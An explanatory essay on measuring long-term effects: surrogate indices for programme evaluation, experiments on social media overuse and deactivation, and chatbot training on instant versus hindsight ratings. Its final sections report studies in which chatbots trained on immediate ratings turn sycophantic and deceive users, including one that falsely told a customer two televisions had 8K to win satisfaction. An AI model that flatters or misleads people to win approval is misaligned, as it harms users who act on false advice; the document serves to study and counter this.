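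The trial does not show exactly what had held the families back. Search help would benefit both a mother who puts off calling landlords because of present bias and one who calls every evening without success. A counsellor might also change what some families want. But if most families had strongly preferred their old areas, practical help finding a flat should not have had such a large effect.

Nobody yet knows whether the Seattle children will earn more. The researchers expect them to because children who grew up in those neighbourhoods in the past did well. In effect, they are using the neighbourhood as a surrogate, an early measurement used to predict a later outcome.

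### Combining early measurements into a forecast

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for predicting a programme's long-term effects from several early outcomes, called surrogates. The method requires two datasets. The first comes from a trial that recorded who received the programme and the participants' early outcomes. The second records both early and late outcomes for different people, and need not show who received the programme.

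The researcher uses the second set to estimate the average late outcome for people with each combination of early results and background. This estimate is the surrogate index. She then calculates the index for everyone in the trial. The predicted long-run effect is the treated group's average index minus the control group's.

With a single surrogate, the calculation can be short. Suppose a training programme raises first-year employment by 10 percentage points. In the other data, people who had a job in their first year later earn $6,000 a year more than people who didn't.

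Predicted effect = 0.10 × $6,000 = $600 a year per trainee

The prediction is correct under three assumptions. The first is that the treated and control groups are comparable at the start, which randomisation ensures. The second, called surrogacy, is that among people with the same early results and background, knowing who was in the programme would not help to predict the late outcome. Surrogacy fails if the programme also teaches skills that do not show up in early jobs. If those skills add $300 a year to the $600 the index predicts, the true effect is $900 and the index understates it by a third.

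The third assumption, comparability, is that people with the same early results and background have the same late outcomes in both datasets. If the trial took place in a town whose main employer later closed, a first-year job there might add only $4,000 a year to later earnings, and the true effect would then be $400.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy can fail even when a programme works entirely through early jobs. People who find work quickly may be more capable and would have earned more later anyway. If their greater ability accounts for $2,000 of the $6,000 difference, getting someone into an early job adds only $4,000, and the true effect is again $400. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, the index predicts a benefit from a programme that does harm.

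An error in the index would also distort our judgement of people's choices. Suppose someone turns down the programme because she would dislike it as much as losing $750 a year. We would judge her refusal right if the programme adds $600 to her annual earnings and wrong if it adds $900.

Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates, because each may pick up an effect that the others miss. In the example with skills, researchers could give everyone a test. If the programme raises scores by 5 points, and the weights estimated from the other data are $5,500 for a first-year job and $70 for each test point, the prediction is 0.10 × 5,500 + 5 × 70 = $900, which is correct.

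### Nine years of job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues for Independence, a programme that helped Californians on welfare find work. In the late 1980s, a randomised trial in Riverside County assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The effect was large at first and then faded.

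The researchers set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The surrogates were each person's employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters. The table compares the index with a naive forecast, which assumes that the average effect so far will last. Both forecasts are in percentage points, and the correct figure is 6.4.

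| Quarters of early data | Naive forecast | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the naive forecast was almost twice the true effect, while the index was very close. For earnings, the index predicted a gain of $239 a quarter, and the actual gain was $249. The index accounted for the effect fading over time because the other counties' records showed how often people with an early job were still working years later.

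However, the researchers knew that six quarters was enough only because they already knew the actual long-run effect. With four quarters of data, the index would have predicted a gain of 4.7 points. They hope to build a library of indices that have worked in past trials, so that others evaluating a new training programme would know how long to wait.

They also used the hidden data to check the assumptions. Among Riverside residents with similar backgrounds and similar records for the first six quarters, those in the programme and those in the control group had almost the same employment over nine years, as surrogacy requires. Comparability failed, because employment in Riverside was about 1.1 percentage points lower than among people with the same early records elsewhere, a gap too large to put down to chance. The predicted effect can still be accurate, because if the index is 1.1 points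 too high for everyone in Riverside, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts the control group's average from the treated group's.

A researcher making a real forecast would not have those later data, so could not run either check. The forecast would depend mostly on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data are consistent with anything from a fall in employment of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Without comparability, the range runs from a fall of 7.6 to a rise of 19.4. In both cases, the early data alone could not show whether the programme had helped or harmed people.

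### How the index performs elsewhere

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared surrogate predictions with actual results from nine long-running trials in development economics. The predictions tended to be too low with every version of the method tested. We would expect this if the early measurements missed some of the ways the programmes worked.

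Training programmes can produce the same error because people in a classroom are not earning. An index based on their earnings during the course would predict too small a gain. Riverside was an easier case because its programme urged people to take any job they could find, so much of the benefit showed up in early employment.

An index might also have failed to show the benefits of Moving to Opportunity. If researchers in 2008 had predicted the children's adult earnings from their schooling, they would probably have forecast little or no gain, because the vouchers had had no detectable effect on schooling by then.

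The method can also overestimate long-term effects. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that people in the older data may have received further help after the early measurements. Suppose people who found work quickly were also more likely to get training from their employers later. The index would attribute the value of that training to the early job, and so overestimate the benefit of a new programme that offers only the job.

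*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) shows that statistical checks may not catch a bad surrogate. It uses a trial that randomly offered job training to some of its 445 participants, in which the training raised 1978 earnings by $1,794. The researchers deliberately chose a surrogate that the training could not have affected, which was earnings in 1975, before the training began. A surrogate index built from the 1978 earnings of a fifth of the participants missed 92 percent of the gain. A check designed to detect such failures did so in only 15 percent of repeated tests. In a trial this small, researchers have to judge a surrogate by what they know about how the programme works.

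The index has done well in some tests. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used it to predict how offers to customers would affect a company's revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, its estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Targeting customers based directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not do detectably better than the company's existing policy.

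Companies can repeat such tests far more often than governments can. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, though their sizes can differ a good deal. They expected confounding to bias any index built from observational records, but two organisations had found that their indices usually led to the same decisions as the true long-run results. Such an index may be good enough for choosing between two versions of a product, but to judge whether a person was right to refuse a programme she disliked, we also need to know the size of the benefit. The experts concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

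## Social media use and the wish to use it less

Online platforms' experiments mostly measure behaviour, such as how long people stay, but many people wish they stayed for less time. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that about 40 percent of 1,933 American smartphone users wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while about 42 percent wanted no change.

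An engineer who sees only hours of use can't tell these two groups apart. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that this can cause harm even on a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy.

### Wanted and unwanted videos

They compare such a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, although the guest was hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

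In their model, a reflective "system 2" knows how much the user wants to watch, but an impulsive "system 1" reacts to each item first. Suppose the office worker opens a video app after dinner. After each video, she still wants another with probability q. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her. But each video also has a probability p of hooking system 1, in which case she goes straight on to the next one whether she wants it or not.

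On average she wants 1/(1 − q) videos. After the last of these, she watches at least one unwanted video with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) unwanted videos. If a wanted video is worth v to her, and the time it takes would be worth W spent on something else, her session is worth:

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Let v be 1.5, W be 1 and q be 0.9. She wants ten videos, and each is worth 0.5 more than the alternative, so she gains 5 from them. She then loses 1 on each unwanted video.

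With p = 0.8: 10 + 4 = 14 videos, worth 5 − 4 = +1

With p = 0.9: 10 + 9 = 19 videos, worth 5 − 9 = −4

A platform that judged the change by session length would count it as an improvement.

She can lose 4 only if she doesn't foresee the loss. In the model, system 2 decides whether to open the app and correctly foresees how long system 1 will keep her there, so she would never open it expecting to lose 4. She could still lose if she underestimated the app's pull, or if a friend sent her a video and she started watching without deciding to.

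For a user who does foresee the pull, sessions lengthen as p rises to 5/6, where she watches five unwanted videos and gains nothing. If p rises further, she stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever p is the only thing the platform can change, the feed with the longest sessions is worth nothing to the user. They suggest that this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

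Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that only system 2's gains and losses count as the user's welfare, much as O'Donoghue and Rabin assume the long-run criterion.

### When longer sessions are better

Sessions can also get longer because a feed has improved. The table shows three changes that each raise the office worker's average session from 14 videos to 19.

| Change to the feed | p | Videos she wants | Value of each | Session length | Net value |
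|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 10 | 1.5 | 14 | +1 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.9 | 10 | 1.5 | 19 | −4 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.8 | 15 | 1.5 | 19 | +3.5 |
| Padded out | 0.8 | 15 | 1.3 | 19 | +0.5 |

The padded feed is like a series of instructional videos that could have been one short video. The user wants to watch them all because she hasn't yet learned what she came for, but she gets less from each. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than another available feed, the most engaging feed must either be harder to stop watching or hold her interest for longer with less valuable items. If no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable, a platform that maximises engagement will come close to maximising welfare.

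Many changes will do both good and harm. Suppose gripping videos are also more enjoyable, so each video is worth 1.5 + 0.4p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the session from 10 videos to 11 and raises its value from 5 to 6. Raising p further to 0.8 lengthens the session to 14 videos but lowers its value to 4.2.

There is some evidence that personalised feeds can help people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings made users substantially better off than a bestseller list did, though the gains were uneven. However, they measured the gains as consumer surplus, which economists usually infer from choices, so they could include choices that people later regretted. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that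 clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. If so, a system that learns from them is more likely to make a feed harder to stop watching.

The difference between an engaging feature and an addictive one now matters in court. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so the companies' usage records alone can't distinguish them.

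### Limits and payments

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated how much social media use is unwanted, using a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day and which most of them could not immediately override. These limits are commitment devices, because people choose them in advance to restrict their later use.

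Setting limits was optional, but 78 percent of participants set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks of access. People who showed more signs of a self-control problem used the limits more, whereas in the grocery-delivery study, customers with more reason to commit were less likely to do so.

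The researchers also offered a separately randomised group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still spent 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This is evidence of habit formation, in which using something now increases the desire for it later.

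Habits make a lapse of self-control more harmful, because extra use this week leads to extra use next week. Allcott and colleagues modeled both effects and estimated that, without self-control problems, participants would spend an average of 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, a 31 percent reduction. According to the later brief, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

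The estimate assumes that the limits eliminated self-control problems, so it may be too low. But the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers think just adding the feature to a phone would have had less effect. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became as common as they are now.

A person can overuse an app and still be better off with it than without it. When p is 0.8, 4 of the office worker's 14 videos (29 percent) are unwanted, but she still gains from opening the app. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs each person about $4.62 over three weeks, or $80 a year, and say that people can still get substantial value from social media.

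Participants' wellbeing reports gave weaker evidence of overuse than their advance choices did. Those paid to cut down scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a wellbeing index, and those offered limits scored 0.04 higher, which is not statistically significant. The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither group reported a significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

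Some participants had to wait two, five or 20 minutes before they could extend a limit. The researchers are comparing these waits to study how much flexibility a commitment device should allow. Even a short wait makes someone who wants to keep scrolling decide a few minutes ahead, when the temptation may be weaker, but she can still extend the limit if she needs the app.

### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

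Other trials paid people to leave a platform entirely. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, a team that included Allcott and Gentzkow tested leaving Facebook for four weeks. In an analysis of 1,637 people, those who left scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a wellbeing index.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, applied the same idea on a much larger scale before the 2020 presidential election. They studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27 percent could earn $150 by staying away for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 by staying away for only the first week. Because both groups could earn money for leaving in the first week, both knew they were in a deactivation study, and the comparison measures the effect of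 the other five weeks.

Meta, which owns both platforms, helped run the study, but the academic researchers were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis. Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. On a given day, 15 to 20 percent of those paid to stay away for six weeks still used the platform, so the researchers adjusted for noncompliance, as Levitt did in his coin-toss study.

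Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. Both effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. The Facebook effect is about 22 percent of the average benefit of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy, and the Instagram effect is about 15 percent.

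Leaving Instagram benefited women aged 18 to 24 the most, by 0.111 standard deviations, while leaving Facebook benefited people over 35 more than younger people. These comparisons are less reliable than the main results because the researchers had not planned them.

Earlier trials found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations. Their results ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, and the trials at both extremes had only about 150 people. Studies without randomisation can be less reliable. When Allcott and colleagues used their own data to compare different users, or the same users over time, the errors were unpredictable and sometimes gave the estimate the wrong sign. Adjusting for people's characteristics did not solve the problem.

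The trial doesn't show how people would feel if they spent less time on their phones. Those who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes, so about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. Among those who left Instagram, total app time didn't fall significantly. The improvement in mood, if real, probably came from using different apps rather than spending more time offline.

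### The payment people ask for

Economists often value a free product by the smallest payment a person would accept to give it up. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and over $300 billion in consumer surplus a year. That is roughly $200 to $1,200 for each of the country's 254 million social media users. By this measure, most people would lose a lot by leaving, yet the people who left in the trials felt slightly better.

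The gap exists partly because the two figures come from different groups of people. The larger deactivation trial accepted only people who would leave Facebook for $25 a week, and fewer than 1 percent of those invited completed it. People who depend on Facebook to run a business or keep in touch with family abroad would have asked for more money, and might have felt worse without it.

People may also value a platform for reasons other than mood. Someone might put up with an irritating feed because it tells her about local events. Like the medical students who cared about prestige, she may be knowingly giving up some happiness.

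Present bias is not an obvious explanation for a high asking price, because a person who names a price for staying off an app over the coming weeks is choosing in advance. If she knows that she overuses the app, she should ask for less, since leaving would also protect her from temptation. But a naive user, who doesn't foresee her overuse, would ask for too much. If the office worker expects to stop after ten videos, she thinks a session is worth 5 and will ask for that much to give it up, but with p = 0.8 it is worth only 1.

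Participants in the 2020 experiment underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. That error seems too small to explain much of the gap, although people could also be wrong about how the time will make them feel.

### Staying because everyone else does

The payment a person asks for to quit also depends on what her friends do. Suppose every student at a college uses Instagram, and one of them would be $20 a month better off if nobody did. If she quit by herself, she would miss invitations and conversations and be $40 a month worse off. She would therefore demand $40 a month to quit by herself, but would pay $20 a month for everyone to quit. An economist who asked only about quitting by herself would conclude that Instagram was worth $40 a month to her, even though she would be better off if nobody used it.

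In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) gave college students real incentives to state what TikTok and Instagram were worth to them. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, both platforms made students better off. When the researchers included the harm to people who don't use a platform, the effect on welfare became negative. They call this a trap because some people use a platform they would prefer did not exist. The results may not apply to older users, who may have less to lose by staying off the platforms.

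The student in the example is right to stay on the platform, and persuading her to leave by herself would make her worse off. She could have no present bias and perfect foresight and still make this choice. But her decision to stay isn't evidence that she is glad the platform exists. As Kőszegi and Rabin showed, choices from a menu don't reveal whether a person would prefer a different menu.

Deactivation trials have the same limitation, because most of a participant's friends stay on the platform. The participant avoids the feed but may also miss events that her friends organise there. If everyone left together, they might organise events some other way, or they might lose touch. A trial that removes scattered individuals can't show which would happen.

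Collective traps can also make self-control problems worse. Allcott and colleagues point out that one person's overuse can draw in her friends, who then form habits of their own. Some parents try to prevent this together through Wait Until 8th, an American campaign in which they pledge not to give a child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same grade and school have signed. By May 2026, at least 37 states had also restricted phones in schools. Allcott and colleagues cite studies suggesting that such restrictions can improve students' wellbeing or academic performance.

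### Why people return

Platforms can try to correct for impulsive use by measuring retention, or whether people keep coming back over weeks or months. This makes sense in the two-system model because the reflective system decides whether to open the app.

Suppose a colleague gets the same value from each video as the office worker, but his time elsewhere is worth only 0.7 per video, compared with 1 for her. When p is 0.8, both open the app and watch an average of 14 videos. When p rises to 0.9, she foresees a loss and stays away, while he still gains 10 × (1.5 − 0.7) − 9 × 0.7 = 1.7 and watches an average of 19. The average session rises from 14 videos to 19, but the platform loses half its users and total viewing falls from 28 videos to 19. Engineers who tracked returning users would notice the problem.

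Retention is hard to use in practice. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, a 2026 paper on platforms such as Pinterest, describes the data as sparse and noisy. The paper's recommendation system instead learns from signals that arrive sooner, including negative reactions and "rabbit holes," in which a user goes from one pin to another. In live tests, this increased engagement and retention. But the office worker's wanted and unwanted videos would both look like rabbit holes, so higher retention doesn't show that users were better off.

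Habit brings people back to an app largely regardless of how much they value it. In the payment experiment, cutting use by 56 minutes a day reduced use over the next three weeks by 19 minutes a day, about a third as much. If increases in use persist in the same way, a feed that adds 30 unwanted minutes a day would still add about 10 minutes a day in the three weeks after the platform removed it. A team that judged the feed by later use would count those 10 minutes in its favour, even though they resulted from unwanted use.

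Using retention to measure what people want also assumes that they open an app deliberately. In the 2020 survey, more than 70 percent of participants said they often or always checked their phone immediately on waking, which may be an impulse rather than a decision. A student who stays on Instagram because her friends do also counts as a retained user, even if she wishes it didn't exist.

A surrogate index that perfectly predicted retention from early clicks would have the same problem, because retention is still behaviour. The platform experts' view that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions is also less reassuring if both are effects on use, because the same bias can influence both measures.

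Surveys can supply a different kind of outcome. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to learn when engagement is a good guide to satisfaction. In their model, if system 1 tends to stay hooked for longer than system 2 stays interested (p greater than q), satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer. If interest tends to last longer, satisfaction eventually rises. A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. It shouldn't simply minimise the difference, because someone who never opens the app has no unwanted use but may be missing something she would enjoy.

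Small changes to an app's design can provide similar evidence. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they had probably already stopped enjoying it. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching.

Users can also try to teach the algorithm what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to engage with a recommendation but can't control for how long. To steer the algorithm towards her interests, she has to consider how engaging now will affect what it shows her later. This is hardest for the people who most need a better feed, those who give too little weight to the future.

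## Chatbots judged at once and judged later

Social media companies learn what people like mainly from clicks and viewing time. Companies that make chatbots such as ChatGPT also show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. These judgements take more thought than a click, but people usually make them moments after reading the answers, before anyone has acted on the advice.

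### Training on instant ratings

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on a huge collection of writing. Developers then adjust the model using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, called a reward model, learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores, while keeping it fairly close to the original model.

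In the usual formula, the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 73 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is 1 point higher, because 1 / (1 + e^−1) is about 0.73. The scores can reflect only what people knew and felt when they compared the answers. If the office worker complains about her boss, and answer A comforts her tonight but encourages her to quit next week without any savings, only the comfort raises A's score.

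Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think instant judgements work well when people can check an answer immediately, for example by running code. They worry more about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals. In one of their examples, a user keeps asking whether a romantic interest likes them, and the chatbot keeps replying that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply is comforting and may be right, but weeks of such replies can stop the user from facing the truth.

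### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how people's opinions of a chatbot change as they keep using it. They wanted to vary how much the chatbot tries to form a relationship with users by joking, claiming to have feelings, talking about itself and taking a personal interest in them.

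A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in these numbers, called a steering vector, that corresponds to relationship-seeking. Adding it makes the model friendlier, and subtracting it makes the model more formal. They used it to make five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether each person discussed personal matters or political issues, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

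After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was from 0 to 100. The friendlier versions scored 11 points higher than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher in the twentieth. Ratings of the friendlier versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19, so the gap shrank by 0.36 points per session:

11 − 19 × 0.36 ≈ 4

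A developer who trained on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people value friendliness. Suppose a friendlier style also makes a chatbot less accurate, and users care about the lost accuracy as much as they would about losing 6 points of engagement.

First session: 11 − 6 = +5

Twentieth session: 4 − 6 = −2

The developer would choose the friendlier style based on the first session but reject it based on the twentieth. Without a cost like this, the later ratings would not change the decision, because after four weeks people still found the friendlier versions more engaging, though not more helpful.

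Participants liked a moderately friendly chatbot best, and the friendliest version put some of them off. On the researchers' scale, 0 is the unmodified model, 0.5 is the most appealing version and 1 is the friendliest. The researchers also tested 100 leading models from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become friendlier, with the typical 2025 model at about 0.28. We would expect this trend if developers train on first impressions, but companies could have other reasons to make chatbots friendly.

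### Missing a chatbot without benefiting from it

Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended. This separation distress was 6 points higher with the friendlier versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the friendlier ones, mainly because of an increase in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Interest in future AI companionship was also about 6 points higher among people who had used the friendlier versions.

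Over the same weeks, participants felt less understood by the chatbot, especially if it was a friendlier version. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while liking it less. Twenty-three percent of individual participants showed this pattern. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendlier chatbot instead of a colder one, one more would develop the pattern.

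At the end of the study, 44 percent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. They were twice as likely to do so as people in a separate study who had talked to it only once. Selection could explain part of the difference, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

Being sad to lose something doesn't mean it was harmful, since people are also sad when a good friend moves away. The researchers gave participants standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks. The friendlier versions had no detectable benefit, with an estimated effect on emotional health of 0.00 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Even the top of that range is a little below the 0.06 that people gained from leaving Facebook, though the two studies measured emotional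 wellbeing differently. Conversations with the friendlier versions put people in a better mood immediately afterwards, but this effect also shrank over time.

These results compare friendlier chatbots with colder ones, so they do not show whether people would be better off with no chatbot. The topic of conversation also mattered. People who discussed personal matters rated the chatbot as more likeable and engaging at first than people who discussed politics did, but after a month their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse. Compared with people who had talked to a chatbot only once, those who discussed personal matters seemed unharmed and those who discussed politics seemed to have benefited slightly. This comparison was not randomised either, but it suggests that the personal conversations may have taken up time people could have spent better.

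People in such trials may not behave as they would at home. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that participants talk to the chatbot on a schedule, know that researchers are recording them, and must be willing to take part. A few minutes of assigned conversation with a chatbot each weekday may also be very different from talking to one for hours every night out of loneliness. Heavy users could be harmed more, or benefit more from the company.

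### Chatbots that agree with everything

A chatbot can also please people by being sycophantic, that is, by agreeing with them whether or not they are right. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares what people choose after a few minutes with what happens over three weeks.

In one experiment, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with each of three versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, another stayed neutral and the third challenged them. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. People who picked it often said it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say they had picked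 the version with the most useful advice.

In the three-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of the three versions or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal topics. The researchers had designed the topics to involve questionable behaviour, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where automatic agreement could do harm.

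People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The two groups spent as much time as each other with other people. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as willing to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The three chatbots did not differ in their effects on emotional wellbeing.

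In the British trial, repeated ratings showed the chatbot's appeal fading. In the sycophancy study, they would not have revealed the problem, because people consistently rated the sycophantic conversations as more helpful and felt increasingly understood. The problem appeared only when the researchers asked about other people. Collecting ratings later is therefore not always enough, because the harm may show up in a part of life that the ratings don't cover.

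The drop in satisfaction was small and is hard to interpret. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points less understood by it than by the people in their lives. With the sycophantic chatbot, that gap was only 0.13 points, and the researchers attribute 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction to this smaller gap. People may have enjoyed their friends' company less, or they may have enjoyed it as much as before but rated it more strictly because they had got used to a listener who always agreed. We also can't tell from the trial whether the sycophantic chatbot lowers satisfaction among the people who would choose it, because the researchers studied choice and long-term use in different groups.

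The evidence that a chatbot's advice helps people who act on it is also weak. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but were no better off in wellbeing. Someone who saw only that people took the advice would probably have concluded that it was good for them. But sound advice about a small problem might not change overall wellbeing.

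### Rating the result instead of the promise

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose changing what people know when they rate an answer. They argue that the value of advice depends on what happens after someone acts on it. A person who rates the advice immediately has to predict the outcome, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes.

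The argument depends on the difference between a conversation's foresight value and its hindsight value. The foresight value is how well the user expects things to turn out, given what she believes after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight value is how well things should turn out according to a forecast that ignores what the chatbot told her.

Suppose the office worker needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a suitable one is worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The shop has one television left, and the chance that it has 8K is 20 percent. If the chatbot tells her this, she buys nothing, and both values are 0. If it convinces her that the chance is 90 percent, she buys the television, and the values are:

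Foresight value: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.8

Hindsight value: 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

Training on the foresight value would favour the misleading answer by 0.8, while training on the hindsight value would favour the honest one by 0.6.

Letting thousands of people follow bad advice so that they could rate the results would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore use a language model to simulate what the user does next and how it turns out, and they show the rater this simulated outcome before the rater judges the conversation. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

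The simulation can be wrong without rewarding misleading answers. If the simulator puts the chance of 8K at 40 percent instead of 20, the misleading answer scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, still below the honest answer's 0. If it puts the chance at 60 percent, the misleading answer scores +0.2, and training will favour it. The chatbot can't make these errors larger by exaggerating, because the simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims to estimate whether the television has 8K.

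Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings become more accurate as the simulation covers more time. If it covers n periods, the error in the estimated difference between two chatbots is at most a fraction δ^n of the largest difference possible, where δ is the ordinary discount factor. With δ at 0.95 a year, the error after a ten-year simulation could still be as much as 0.95^10, or 60 percent, of that largest difference. The simulation would have to cover about 45 years to reduce this limit to 10 percent. A customer might not know for decades whether she was right to leave school, whereas she learns whether her television has 8K as soon as she turns it on.

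### A shop with hidden features

Liang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated shop. The customer needs a particular feature and can see three products, but only the chatbot can see the full list of each product's features. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the feature scores −1. One who buys a product with the feature scores the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price she paid. If she pays $1,500 for a television with the feature when the cheapest one costs $1,000, she scores about 0.67.

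The researchers trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, using two common methods. In offline training, the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. In online training, it keeps producing new answers, which a reward model scores. The table shows the average satisfaction rating, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average score for what customers bought.

| Training | Satisfaction rating | Score for purchases |
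|---|---|---|
| Instant ratings, offline | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Instant ratings, online | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings, offline | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, online | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Customers of the chatbot trained on instant ratings were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. Their average score was −0.71, and since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71 percent of them bought something unsuitable. In one example, this chatbot told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that none of the products did.

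Hindsight training also worked with a much weaker simulator. When the researchers used the small model itself to simulate outcomes, the online version's average score for purchases fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They found the same general pattern in two other tasks, recommending restaurants and advising on courses.

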